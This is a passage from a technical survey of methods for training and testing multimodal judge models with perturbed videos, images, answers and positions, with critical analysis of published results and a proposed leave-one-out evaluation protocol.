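| Judge | HM3D accuracy | HM3D RMSE | ScanNet accuracy | ScanNet RMSE | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, untrained | 33.71 | 3.84 | 32.44 | 4.16 | 33.08 |
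| After the first stage only | 32.14 | 3.78 | 31.24 | 3.88 | 31.69 |
| EQA-RM, one critique | 39.16 | 3.08 | 45.78 | 2.83 | 42.47 |
| EQA-RM, 32 critiques | 58.65 | 2.92 | 65.06 | 2.54 | 61.86 |
| RoVRM | 38.12 | 3.34 | 40.23 | 3.16 | 39.18 |
| VisualPRM | 40.07 | 3.56 | 37.41 | 3.41 | 38.74 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 57.88 | 5.32 | 54.12 | 4.29 | 56.00 |
| GPT-4o | 60.17 | 6.85 | 56.72 | 5.31 | 58.45 |
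| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 61.25 | 4.87 | 58.33 | 3.81 | 59.79 |

The two-point tolerance makes these accuracies less impressive than they look. A judge that gave every answer a 3 would be accurate whenever the reference was between 1 and 5, and one that always gave an 8 would be accurate whenever it was between 6 and 10. Together they cover every possible score on a scale from 1 to 10, which is the scale in the scoring prompt. One of them must therefore be accurate at least half the time, without reading anything. EQA-RM with one critique scores 42.47%, below that level. (The paper's text gives the scale as 0 to 10, and any references of 0 would lower the 50% slightly.)

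The accuracy with 32 critiques is above 50%, but a judge that always gave the same score could match it if 62% of the reference scores were 6 or higher. Chen and colleagues don't report how the reference scores are distributed, which also makes the RMSE hard to interpret. If half the reference scores were 3 and half were 8, a judge that always gave 5.5 would have an RMSE of 2.5, better than EQA-RM's. If half were 2 and half were 9, its RMSE would be 3.5, which is worse than EQA-RM's. Some of the improvement from training could therefore come from learning which scores are common.

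The comparison with the commercial judges is also unreliable. GPT-4o's two HM3D figures contradict each other. If 60.17% of its scores were within two points and all the others were off by the full ten, its RMSE would be

$$\sqrt{0.6017 \times 2^2 + 0.3983 \times 10^2} \approx 6.50,$$

yet the reported value is 6.85. At least one of the two figures must be wrong.

### The gain from sampling more critiques

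Training added 9.4 points to overall accuracy, and combining 32 critiques added another 19.4, about two thirds of the total improvement. Chen and colleagues sampled the critiques with some randomness and combined the scores by majority vote or averaging. They do not say which method produced the 61.86%.

Combining critiques removes errors that vary from one critique to the next. If the reference is 4 and the judge gives 1, 7, 3 and 6 in four critiques, only two of the scores are within two points of the reference, but the average is 4.25. Combining doesn't remove an error that every critique shares, so if the judge always trusts a tidy trace, the average will also be too high.

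Most of EQA-RM's error was shared across its critiques. Squaring the RMSEs in the table shows that about 81% of the mean squared error on ScanNet, and 90% on HM3D, remained after 32 critiques. Accuracy rose so much because many scores moved from just outside the two-point limit to just inside it.

Chen and colleagues also sampled critiques from the untrained model. Its RMSE improved with more critiques but its accuracy did not, and they conclude that the benefit of sampling comes from their training. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible, because they published no sampled results for the judge after the first stage alone or for one trained with plain GRPO.

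The claim that EQA-RM outperforms the commercial judges depends entirely on sampling. It is 17 points behind Gemini-2.5-Flash with one critique and 2.1 points ahead with 32, but that lead is within the noise of a test this size. No sampled results are available for the commercial judges. On HM3D, both Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o are still ahead.

Sampling critiques also takes a lot of compute when the judge supplies a training reward. If a video model writes eight answers to each question and the judge writes 32 critiques of each answer, that makes 256 critiques per question.

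### New scenes and different types of question

Training improved the judge's results much less on HM3D (5.5 points) than on ScanNet (13.3 points), so some of what it learned seems specific to ScanNet, even though both collections show indoor rooms and the same two models produced the answers and reference scores for both. The ScanNet gain is much larger than the noise. The HM3D gain is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real but less certain.

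Chen and colleagues also give ScanNet accuracy by type of question, in percent:

| Question type | Untrained | EQA-RM, one critique | EQA-RM, 32 critiques | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 30.30 | 36.36 | 68.18 | 69.23 |
| Object location | 36.76 | 50.81 | 69.73 | 62.15 |
| Attributes | 38.69 | 51.82 | 71.53 | 61.07 |
| Spatial understanding | 29.41 | 26.05 | 37.82 | 38.92 |
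| Object state | 29.88 | 21.95 | 37.20 | 51.88 |
| Function | 38.71 | 45.97 | 66.94 | 64.05 |
| World knowledge | 27.34 | 35.94 | 57.81 | 61.51 |

Training lowered accuracy on object state and spatial understanding. Neither drop is large enough to be statistically clear, but there is no sign that training helped on these questions. Questions about object state would include whether a chair is tucked in, and their answers usually can't be guessed from the kind of room. Even with 32 critiques, EQA-RM was almost 15 points behind Gemini-2.5-Flash on object state.

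However, this breakdown doesn't fit the main results. The percentages for the untrained and trained judges are only possible if the seven groups together contain at least 923 answers, but the ScanNet test set has 713. With the smallest group sizes that fit, EQA-RM's accuracy with one critique would be 38.9% instead of 45.78%. The breakdown probably comes from a different version of the test set, so it is better evidence of how accuracy differs between question types than of overall accuracy.

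### What each bonus contributed

Chen and colleagues repeated the second stage with different combinations of bonuses to find out which ones mattered. Each run started from the first-stage judge, and the results are for one critique per answer.

| Bonuses added to the accuracy and format rewards | Overall accuracy (%) | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 32.65 | 4.04 |
| Shuffled frames | 34.08 | 3.98 |
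| Masked frames | 29.83 | 4.07 |
| Jumbled reasoning | 42.40 | 3.07 |
| Shuffled and masked frames | 40.52 | 2.89 |
| Shuffled frames and jumbled reasoning | 42.45 | 3.01 |
| Masked frames and jumbled reasoning | 42.44 | 2.85 |
| All three | 42.47 | 2.95 |

The plain GRPO run is the right kind of control because it differs from the full method only in the bonuses. Oddly, although this run rewarded accurate scores directly, its judge ended up slightly less accurate than the untrained model and had a higher RMSE than after the first stage. Any successful run would look good beside a control that didn't improve, and plain GRPO might have closed much of the gap with the full method if it had been given more updates or a steeper accuracy reward.

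Each accuracy in the table has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the size of the test set alone. If the errors are independent, two runs would need to differ by about 3.5 points before this noise became an unlikely explanation. Removing any one of the three bonuses from the full method lowered accuracy by two points or less, so none was clearly necessary.

The only clear difference is between the top three rows, at 30% to 34%, and the other five, at 41% to 42%. The judge trained with only the bonus for jumbled reasoning scored 42.40%, and adding both visual bonuses raised this by 0.07 points. This is a poor result for a method meant to make the judge use the video, since a judge can notice jumbled steps without looking at any frames.

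The two visual bonuses are harder to explain. The bonus for shuffled frames raised plain GRPO's accuracy by 1.4 points and the bonus for masked frames lowered it by 2.8, but using both raised it by 7.9. Chen and colleagues suggest that masking keeps the judge from relying too heavily on other cues, such as temporal ones. This doesn't explain the larger gain from using both, because the bonus for shuffled frames produced almost no gain by itself.

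Under the published formula, the bonuses cancel and all eight runs should have made the same kind of updates. Their results could still differ by chance, and Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show by how much. If chance alone had produced three poor runs out of eight, the probability of those being the top three rows would be 1 in 56. That is some evidence for the other explanation, that the training code assigns the bonus differently from the formula. But the pattern was noticed after the fact, and three or more runs each of plain GRPO and the full method would be far better evidence.

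The bonuses had little effect without the first stage. Plain GRPO applied directly to the untrained model reached 29.83%, and adding all three bonuses gave 32.09%, still below the untrained model's 33.08%. The first stage alone didn't help either. Only combining it with the bonuses did, so Chen and colleagues consider the first stage essential.

### No direct measure of sensitivity

Chen and colleagues test the judge on new scenes with HM3D, but they report no tests on new perturbations. They also don't give the trained judge's test scores for shuffled frames, masked frames or jumbled traces. They plot the bonuses during training, but a judge can earn those while ignoring the perturbation.

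They also didn't test the judge without frames. This would require only one more run of the trained model over the 1,536 test answers, with blank images. If accuracy stayed near 42%, the video would be contributing little to the judge's accuracy. A comparison with the untrained model would show whether training had increased the video's contribution.

The published critiques don't show whether EQA-RM uses the video. For "Where can I charge my computer?", it gave the correct answer a 10, the same as the reference score. Its critique mentions the power strip, the floor, the table and the wheels of a chair, all of which also appear in the reasoning trace. Its main complaint is that the answer could be more concise. A judge could have written this critique from the answer and the reasoning trace, without access to the video.

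In the backpack case, the answer put the backpack next to the chair, but it was actually next to the bed. EQA-RM placed it between the two and gave a 7, again matching the reference score. The trace never describes the backpack as near the bed, so this detail may have come from the frames. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically evaluate whether the critiques are faithful.

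### Later work

As of October 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of EQA-RM and no study that uses its training method for another judge. The closest is *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, which reproduced T-GRPO's shuffled-frame bonus as a baseline for a model that answers questions rather than a judge. *IsoVRBench* tested nine reward models for sensitivity to frame order, and six scored at or below chance on shuffled frames, but it did not test EQA-RM.

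## Other ways to train a judge on altered inputs

EQA-RM compares a judge's average accuracy on intact and perturbed inputs. Most other teams that train judges on altered inputs instead build altered examples whose correct verdict they know, and reward the judge for giving that verdict. This reward can differ from one output to the next, so it doesn't cancel within a group as the EQA-RM bonus does. The judge learns different things depending on which part of the input the developer alters.

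### Perturbed videos as examples of bad videos

Shuffling a video's frames rarely changes whether an answer about a room is right, but it does make the video worse. A judge that rates generated videos can therefore learn from shuffled clips without any questions. *GT-SVJ* (Shekhar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) trains such a judge to predict which of two generated videos people will prefer. The judge isn't given the prompts used to generate the videos.

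The judge starts out as CogVideoX, a model that generates videos and so has already learned a good deal about how scenes move. CogVideoX works on latent frames, each of which compresses about four ordinary frames. In the first stage of training, the judge learns to assign every clip an energy, a number that should be low for real footage and high for generated or perturbed clips. It trains on about 20,000 real clips from the internet and about 30,000 clips from video generators, along with perturbed copies. This stage needs no human labels.

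Shekhar and colleagues perturb the latent frames in five ways:

- A frame shuffle puts some of the latent frames in random order.
- A frame drop replaces some of them with a copy of the one before.
- A noisy segment adds random noise to one stretch of the clip.
- A patch swap exchanges one region of the picture between two stretches.
- A slice swap exchanges two whole stretches.

Write $e(x)$ for the energy of a clip, $x^+$ for real clips and $x^-$ for all others. The loss is

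$$\mathbb{E}[e(x^+)] - \mathbb{E}[e(x^-)] + \beta\left(\mathbb{E}[e(x^+)^2] + \mathbb{E}[e(x^-)^2]\right), \qquad \beta = 0.2.$$

The first two terms push the energies apart, and the squared terms keep them from growing without limit. The loss reaches its minimum of −2.5 when every real clip has an energy of −2.5 and every other clip has an energy of +2.5.

When Shekhar and colleagues trained their judge only on real and generated clips, its loss quickly approached the minimum and its gradients shrank to almost nothing. They conclude that it had learned superficial differences between camera footage and generator output. The loss fell more slowly when the training data included perturbed copies of real clips, which don't have those differences.

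They also used the harder perturbations more often, measuring difficulty by how long the judge kept learning when trained on each one alone. For real clips, 20% of the comparisons used a patch swap and only 4% used a slice swap. A slice swap exchanges whole stretches of video, and it is the easiest change to detect because it leaves abrupt cuts that a judge can spot without following the events.

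Perturbing latent frames may leave another sign that the input was altered. CogVideoX's encoder computes each latent frame partly from earlier frames, so reordering the latent frames can produce a sequence that no real video would produce. A judge could learn to detect that mismatch, which would never occur in use. Reordering the video frames before encoding them would avoid the problem.

The second stage uses 30,400 videos with human annotations. The judge learns to predict ratings of 21 aspects of quality and then to combine them into a single score $r$. For a pair in which people preferred one video, the loss for the combined score is the Bradley–Terry loss,

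$$-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $r^+$ is the score of the preferred video and $r^-$ the score of the other. The loss falls as the preferred video's lead grows.

The table shows percentage agreement with human preferences, excluding ties. VisionReward and VideoReward are earlier judges built on models that take video and text.

| Judge | GenAI-Bench | MonteBench | VideoReward-Bench |
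|---|---|---|---|
| GT-SVJ | 75.15 | 77.76 | 68.57 |
| GT-SVJ, clips of uniform length only | 62.41 | 76.12 | 65.37 |
| GT-SVJ, no first stage | 59.12 | 73.59 | 63.21 |
| VisionReward | 72.41 | 72.10 | 67.59 |
| VideoReward | 72.89 | 62.25 | 73.59 |

GT-SVJ leads on two of the three benchmarks with far fewer human annotations than VideoReward (182,000) or VisionReward (2 million). Leaving out the first stage lowers its scores by 4 to 16 points, but the perturbations don't account for all of that difference, because the full version also trains on clips cut to varying lengths. The version trained only on clips of uniform length beats the one with no first stage by just 2 to 3 points, so most of the large gain on GenAI-Bench seems to depend on the varying lengths.

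Only one comparison, on validation data, isolates the effect of the perturbations. Adding all five raised agreement with human preferences by 2% to 3% and made training converge faster. Shekhar and colleagues don't report benchmark results for a judge trained without them, so it's unclear how much of the lead on the two benchmarks comes from training on perturbed videos.

### Training a judge to prefer the correct order

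*Order Matters* (Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that, unlike GT-SVJ, has to recognize the correct order of events. The judge reads the written steps of a recipe, looks at two sequences of images, and picks the sequence that follows the steps. One sequence is intact, and the other either contains one to three images from a different recipe or has its images in the wrong order. The written steps determine which sequence is right, which avoids the ambiguity of asking whether a shuffled video still supports an answer.

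The pairs come from 100 cooking sequences with an average of 4.7 images. Half of the 600 basic pairs contain foreign images and half contain reordered ones, and every pair appears in several prompt layouts. Ianaro and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, a model with about 7 billion parameters, to give the correct choice. In some runs it also learned to reproduce explanations that Gemini-2.5-Flash had written. The loss for those runs is

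$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{choice}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each part. The intact sequence came first in about half the pairs, so the judge couldn't succeed by always choosing the same position.

With explanations, the untrained model chose correctly in 65% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. Training on one prompt layout raised this to 67%, and training on several raised it to 72%. Training mainly improved accuracy at spotting foreign images, where the best trained judge reached 82%. On reordered images, no trained judge exceeded 62%, and the paper's supplement gives the maximum as 56%.

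Even these figures may be too high. The results table covers 4,620 comparisons, the size of the whole dataset, but the test split has only 469. The trained judges may therefore have been tested on pairs from their own training data. The same pair also appears in different layouts, so a random split could put one version in the training set and another in the test set.

The only control is the untrained model. Without a judge trained on ordinary preference pairs, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the altered sequences and how much from practice with the task. Practice clearly matters, since varying the prompt layout improved the judge more than training on a single layout did.

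Ianaro and colleagues attribute the poor results on order to the architecture of these models, which makes some positions in a sequence more influential than others. Their tests of larger models complicate this explanation. Gemma-4-31B reached 91% on the recipe pairs without fine-tuning. It gave no usable answer in 1,622 of 4,200 comparisons, and if the 91% leaves those out, it was right in only about 56% of all comparisons. When two neighbouring images were swapped, its accuracy fell from 92% for the first two images to 58% for the last two, while the smaller judges tended to do slightly better on later swaps. A single architectural cause would have to explain both patterns. 100 recipes may also be too few to learn about order from.

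### Altering the answer and leaving the image alone

A judge of answers normally receives a genuine image and an answer that may be wrong. A developer can reproduce this in training by editing the answer instead of the image. The training images are then the same kind the judge receives in use, and learning to recognise black patches or scrambled clips doesn't improve its training performance. GEDR tests the same comparison by measuring whether the judge scores a correct answer above a copy with a false visual claim.

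Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, first measured how often judges fail to prefer a correct answer over a copy with false visual details. They also asked each judge the underlying question about the image separately. Flex-Judge, which had learned to judge from text alone, failed in 23.5% of cases. In 9.4% of all cases it also got the direct question wrong, but in the other 14.1% it answered that question correctly and still misjudged the pair. About 60% of its errors were therefore not simple failures to read the image. Zou and colleagues illustrated the same problem with worked cases.

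#### Building the false answers

Park and colleagues build their training data from answers in an existing preference dataset. With the chart used earlier, the steps would look like this:

1. Take an answer that an earlier rater or process preferred, and have a strong model such as GPT-5 check it against the answer key. Suppose it reads: "March is at 40 and April at 30, so March is 10 higher."
2. Have the model list the visual details that the answer depends on, here the heights of the two bars.
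3. Have it rewrite the answer with a false detail and the same reasoning: "March is at 60 and April at 30, so March is 30 higher."
4. Have it write another version with a false detail and a mistake in the reasoning: "March is at 60 and April at 30, so March is 20 higher."

They discard any rewrite whose final answer still matches the key. The main training set has about 3,000 examples, each with an unedited image, a correct answer, an answer with a visual error, and an answer with both kinds of error.

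#### The ranking reward

The judge scores all three answers, and its reward depends on how it ranks them:

| Best | Middle | Worst | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Visual error | Both errors | 1 |
| Correct | Both errors | Visual error | 2/3 |
| Visual error | Correct | Both errors | 2/3 |
| Visual error | Both errors | Correct | 1/3 |
| Both errors | Correct | Visual error | 1/3 |
| Both errors | Visual error | Correct | 0 |

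An output in the wrong format gets no reward. Otherwise, three answers form three pairs, and the reward is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order, though Park and colleagues describe it in terms of edit distance.

A judge can earn most of this reward without the image. The answer with both errors contains an arithmetic error in its text (60 minus 30 is not 20), so a judge that sees only the text can rank it last. If it guesses at random between the other two answers, its reward is 1 when it guesses right and 2/3 when it guesses wrong, for an average of 5/6.

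GRPO compensates for the small remaining gap between rewards by dividing by their standard deviation. If every output in a group ranks the answer with both errors last and half of them rank the other two correctly, the rewards of 1 and 2/3 become advantages of +1 and −1. Training therefore continues to push the judge to use the image after it has learned all it can from the text.

One drawback is that two very different mistakes both earn a reward of 2/3. Ranking the visual error above the correct answer is the fault the training is meant to fix, while ranking two wrong answers in the wrong order hardly matters. A developer who cares mostly about visual errors could lower the reward for the first mistake.

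#### What the false answers added

Training raised Flex-Judge's accuracy on correct answers paired with visual errors from 76.6% to 85.7%. Both kinds of failure became less common, and cases where the judge had the right answer but misjudged the pair fell from 14.1% to 7.6%. However, the test pairs contain the same kind of edit as the training data. The baseline judges also had none of this training, so training on ordinary preference pairs might have produced part of the gain.

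An ablation on human-labeled answers separates the effect of the data from the effect of the reward. Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge three times, with 10,000 examples each time. The pairwise reward in the table is 1 when the better answer gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. The first two columns of results show the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. The published average differs from the mean of the benchmark's 14 datasets, so the table also includes that mean, calculated from the published results for each dataset.

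| Training data and reward | Correlation, published average | Correlation, mean of 14 datasets | Accuracy on pairs, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.404 | 0.303 | 0.623 |
| Ordinary pairs, pairwise reward | 0.454 | 0.332 | 0.641 |
| False answers, pairwise reward | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.644 |
| False answers, ranking reward | 0.476 | 0.359 | 0.648 |

Ordinary pairs produced most of the improvement. With the reward held constant, replacing them with false answers raised the published average by 0.004 and lowered the mean of the 14 datasets by the same amount, and both changes are too small to mean much. The ranking reward added more, but it requires answers of graded quality, and no run combines it with graded answers from another source. So the false answers may have helped mainly by making a ranking possible.

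The same discrepancy affects the claim that the trained judge matches GPT-4o at scoring single answers. The published averages are 0.466 for the judge (from the main run with about 3,000 examples) and 0.439 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's average is the mean across the 14 datasets, but the judge's mean across the same datasets is only 0.350.

With this method, the judge may also learn to recognise the style of the false answers, because a rewriting model wrote them while the correct answers come from an older dataset. Running the trained judge without images would reveal this, as it did for the false traces in GroundJudge.

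### Swapping the two candidates

Judges that compare two answers also tend to favour one because of its position. Before Kumar and colleagues added a reward to discourage this, their judge, MJ1, chose the first answer about twice as often as the second, even though the better answer appeared equally often in each position.

MJ1 writes its judgment in five stages. It describes the images, lists the claims that each response makes, checks those claims against its description, evaluates both responses, and gives two different scores. To test for position bias, Kumar and colleagues swap the two responses and exchange the labels A and B throughout the first three stages. They delete the evaluation and the scores and have the judge write those parts again. If its preference moves with the response, the consistency reward $R_{\text{cons}}$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The full reward is

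$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{cons}},$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is at most 0.2 and $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. For each input, the judge writes 32 outputs and then a swapped ending for each. An output's advantage is its reward minus the mean of all 64. The swap is cheap, because the judge rewrites only the last two stages.

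This reward depends only indirectly on the images. A judge that always prefers the longer response will choose it in either position and earn the full consistency reward without looking at the images. The swapped ending also comes after the judge's own description, so the judge can base the new scores on that text alone. The swap can therefore teach a judge to make its scores agree with its written checks, but it can't ensure that the checks agree with the image.

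Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could write coherent text with no basis in the images and still pass the swap. They consider this difficult because invented descriptions will lead to wrong verdicts on pairs where the image matters. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the reward for correct verdicts and, as they point out, on training data with enough pairs that a judge can't decide from the text alone.

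They do have some evidence that an untrained judge's consistency depends on the images. When it followed the five stages, it was most consistent with the right images, less consistent with a blank one, and least consistent with images from other pairs. A wrong image probably leads the judge to describe a scene that conflicts with the responses, which makes its verdict unstable. The experiment doesn't show whether rewarding consistency makes a judge use the images more.

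Training raised the judge's accuracy on the 4,000 pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2 from 58.5% to 77.0%. That is slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3%, although sampling error alone could explain a difference that small. The judge gained at least 16 points in each of the benchmark's four parts, including the one on conversations that mix text and images, for which it had no dedicated training data. But Kumar and colleagues did not train a judge without the consistency reward for comparison, so most of the 18.5-point gain could have come from the 70,000 training examples, from imitating another model's critiques before reinforcement learning, or from the reward for correct verdicts.

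### Hiding the judge's own critique

A generative reward model can misdescribe a video in its critique and then base its score on that critique. *Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by sometimes hiding the critique. Its judge, DeScore, rates how well a generated video matches its prompt. DeScore writes a critique, and then a separate scoring module reads the video, the prompt and the critique and outputs a score.

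In the first stage of training, DeScore learns from critiques written in advance. With probability $p$, Wang and colleagues remove the judge's entire critique, so the score depends only on the video and the prompt. They do not mask any frames, and there is no reasoning trace from another model to mask because DeScore judges videos.

The mask is especially useful because they keep a critique only if the preference it implies agrees with the human label. During this stage, a scoring module could therefore fit the labels perfectly by reading the critiques and ignoring the footage. In use, some critiques will be wrong, and such a module would repeat their mistakes.

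The mask discourages this by raising the Bradley–Terry loss of a module that relies only on the critiques. Suppose such a module scores the preferred video 2 points higher when it sees the critiques. Its loss is then $-\log \sigma(2) \approx 0.13$. Without the critiques it can't tell the videos apart, so it scores them equally and its loss is $-\log \sigma(0) \approx 0.69$. If the mask hides the critiques half the time, the average loss is about 0.41. A module that can also get a 2-point lead from the footage alone has a loss of 0.13 whether or not the critiques are hidden.

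The second stage trains the critique and the score separately. GRPO rewards critiques for correct format, accurate ratings of specific aspects of the video, and length, while the Bradley–Terry loss continues to train the score. The length reward is 0 below 500 tokens and reaches its maximum at 2,000. Rewarding length is risky if a judge attends less to images as it writes more, as Kumar and colleagues suggest. Wang and colleagues describe the mask only for the first stage, so nothing in the second stage directly prevents the scoring module from relying on the critique again.

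They report that DeScore outperforms earlier video judges on data like its training data and on other benchmarks. These comparisons test the whole method, including the separate scoring module and the two stages, so they don't measure how much the mask contributes.

A developer could apply the same idea to judges of answers by hiding the judged model's reasoning trace in some training examples. The judge would then have to score "Yes, all of them" from the frames, without the model's argument about the chairs. This might reduce the leniency that Cai and colleagues found when they attached explanations to wrong answers, but DeScore provides no evidence on that point.

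### Masking the region that a judge cites

If a judge names the part of the image that supports its verdict, hiding that part should affect its output more than hiding a random part of the same size. In *VISEXMEM*, Roy, Leiter and Eger base their training on this comparison. They tried it first as a bonus within GRPO and then as a direct objective, which they preferred.

The way GRPO works suggests a reason to agree with them. Let $d_{\text{cited}}$ and $d_{\text{random}}$ be the drops in the log-probability of the judge's critique under the two masks. A simple direct objective, given here only as an illustration, would be to minimise

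$$\max\left(0,\; m - (d_{\text{cited}} - d_{\text{random}})\right),$$

where $m$ is the margin that the developer wants. Suppose $m$ is 0.05, and every output in a group has a drop of 0.05 for the cited region and 0.04 for the random one. The difference is 0.01, so no output earns a bonus for reaching the margin. The advantages then contain no information about image use. The direct objective is 0.04 for every output, and its gradient can still change how the judge responds to the masks.

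The judge can satisfy a direct objective by becoming less certain whenever the cited region is hidden, without reading that region any better when it is visible. Training therefore still needs a reward for accurate scores on intact images. The judge may also cite the wrong region. If it bases its verdict on the curtains and cites them, hiding them will have a large effect, even though they provide no information about the chairs.

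### Choosing among the designs

The table compares the designs by the task they suit and the evidence for the alteration itself, as opposed to the whole training method.

| Design | What changes in training | Suitable for | Evidence for the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekhar and colleagues | The video | Rating the quality of generated videos | 2% to 3% better agreement on validation data |
| Ianaro and colleagues | Images in a sequence, or their order | Comparing sequences against written steps | Gains mainly on foreign images; order stays near chance; no trained control |
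| Park and colleagues | Visual claims in the answer | Scoring or ranking answers about images | Little or no gain over ordinary pairs under the same reward |
| Kumar and colleagues | The position of the two responses | Comparing two responses | First-position preference largely gone; no accuracy result without the swap |
| Wang and colleagues | The judge's critique, hidden at random | Judges with a separate scoring module | Results for the whole method only |
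| Roy, Leiter and Eger | The region that the judge cites | Judges that can point to their evidence | Direct objective preferred to a GRPO bonus |

For a judge of answers about video, false visual claims are the best place to start. They suit almost any question and leave the footage intact, and a text model can write them easily. The ablation by Park and colleagues is a reason to mix them with ordinary preference pairs and to expect little improvement on general benchmarks. If the judge compares two answers, swapping them is also easy to add. Altered footage makes more sense when the judge rates the video itself, or when the developer knows how the alteration changes the correct answer.

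A developer can also have the judge check visual claims explicitly, without perturbing any inputs. The first three stages of MJ1 do this. For the dining room, the judge would describe where each chair stands, extract the answer's claim that all the chairs are tucked in, and mark it as false. When Kumar and colleagues prompted an untrained model to follow all five stages, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. With 500 pairs in each test, the second gain could easily be noise, and the first is not certain either. The method also depends on the judge's description. If the judge misreads the position of the far chair, every later check will repeat the error, and if it has already read the answer, it may copy the answer's claims into its description. Having the judge describe the frames before it receives the answer would prevent the copying,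 but the judge could still misread the frames.

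## Testing the trained judge on perturbations it has not seen

A judge trained on masked frames may learn to check an answer against the evidence, or just to change its score when a black patch appears. Either behavior can earn the bonus and will pass a test that also uses black patches. To tell them apart, a developer needs to test the judge on perturbations that were not used in training.

### Four kinds of generalisation

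Suppose the training videos show dining rooms, and a black square sometimes hides the chair on the far side. The developer could then run four kinds of test:

- A test on new scenes uses the same black squares in videos of other rooms.
- A test on new strengths makes the squares smaller or fainter, so that they hide half the chair or only dim it.
- A test on new kinds of perturbation makes a change that the judge never met in training, such as editing the frames so that the chair really is tucked in.
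- A test on real errors leaves the video alone. Another model has watched it and wrongly written that all the chairs are tucked in, and the judge has to notice.

Testing the judge on real errors matters most, because catching them is its job. But this test is poor at explaining failures, because a judge can miss a real error for many reasons and can catch one from the wording alone. Held-out perturbations are better for that because they change one thing at a time. Good results on new scenes are weak evidence that a judge will handle real errors or held-out perturbations well. EQA-RM's results on HM3D are even weaker evidence, because those inputs were all intact.

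### A leave-one-out protocol

Suppose the developer has four kinds of perturbation. To test how well a judge handles kinds it has not seen, the developer trains four judges, each on three of the kinds, and tests each judge on the kind it was not trained on.

Each test item is one answer that the judge scores twice, once with the intact frames and once with the perturbed ones. In half the items, the perturbation makes a right answer wrong or hides the evidence for it, so the score should fall. In the other half, it makes a wrong answer right or hides the evidence against it, so the score should rise. An item counts as correct if the score moves in the right direction, and as half correct if it doesn't move. A judge that ignores the frames gets 50%, and so does one that marks down every video that looks edited.

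The result for a left-out kind means little without three comparisons:

1. The untrained judge shows what the starting model could already do.
2. A judge trained without the bonus, on the same intact examples and for the same number of updates, shows how much comes from ordinary practice at judging.
3. A judge trained on all four kinds shows how much there was to gain.

Write $a_{\text{out}}$ for the accuracy of the judge that never saw the tested kind, $a_{\text{plain}}$ for the judge trained without the bonus, and $a_{\text{all}}$ for the judge trained on everything. The share of the gain that carries over to the unseen kind is

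$$\frac{a_{\text{out}} - a_{\text{plain}}}{a_{\text{all}} - a_{\text{plain}}}.$$

All the judges trained with perturbations should see the same number of perturbed examples, so a judge trained without one kind needs more examples of the others. Leaving out each of four kinds in turn requires six trained judges, or 18 training runs if each judge is trained three times.

The numbers in this table are invented. They give accuracy in percent on 400 items of each kind.

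| Kind tested | Untrained | Trained without bonus | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves of the clip swapped | 54 | 56 | 70 | 74 | 78% |
| Clip reversed | 53 | 55 | 71 | 75 | 80% |
| Evidence hidden | 62 | 66 | 68 | 86 | 10% |
| Object altered | 64 | 71 | 76 | 83 | 42% |

The top two rows may overstate how well the training carries over to new perturbations. Swapping the halves and reversing the clip both change the order of events, so each judge was trained on a perturbation similar to the one left out. The developer should also train a judge without either. If that judge scored 57% on swapped halves, only 1 of the 18 points gained would have carried over from the other kinds of perturbation.

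When evidence is hidden, the judge is six points better than the untrained one, but training without the bonus accounts for four of those points. The other two are within the noise, because the difference between two judges' accuracies has a standard error of about 2.2 points if they disagree on 20% of 400 items. When objects are altered, the judge is 12 points better than the untrained one and five points better than the one trained without the bonus. The five-point gain is a little more than two standard errors, which is modest evidence that the judge learned something general.

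Testing on new perturbation strengths requires no extra training runs, because the developer can take the judge trained on all four kinds of perturbation and test it on weaker and stronger versions of each. Testing on real errors requires wrong answers from models that were not used to produce the training data, labeled by people who watched the videos.

### Single-property tests for judges of generated videos

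*IsoVRBench* offers test material of this sort, though for judges that rate generated videos rather than answers. Each pair contains a video that a strong generator made from a written prompt and a worse version with one property changed. Nobody has to label the pairs, because the original is better by construction. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each of eight changes.

A change should be visible to people, affect only the intended property, and produce a result that looks like something a generator might make. People compared 45 pairs for each change and agreed with the intended label on 347 of the 360 pairs. For regenerated motion, they also compared single frames from the two versions and saw no difference in quality in 41 of 45 cases. The three changes that swap in a weaker generator affect more than one property by design, since a weaker generator is worse in several ways at once.

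The table gives accuracy in percent, where chance is 50%. The best reward model differs from row to row, and the last row gives the highest average that any single reward model achieved.

| How the worse video differs | Best of nine reward models | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-VL-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six segments in a new order (shuffled frames) | 60.8 | 58.9 | 57.1 | 100 |
| 8 to 12 frames kept, each repeated until the next (held frames) | 71.6 | 64.7 | 60.8 | 93 |
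| Motion regenerated between fixed frames | 84.7 | 57.5 | 64.8 | 100 |
| One attribute changed in the generator's prompt | 78.9 | 71.4 | 74.2 | 98 |
| 8 generation steps instead of 50 | 80.5 | 77.1 | 73.5 | 84 |
| Weaker generator, same first frame | 76.3 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 98 |
| Weaker generator | 89.6 | 85.5 | 82.6 | 98 |
| Weakest generator | 81.6 | 76.0 | 72.8 | 100 |
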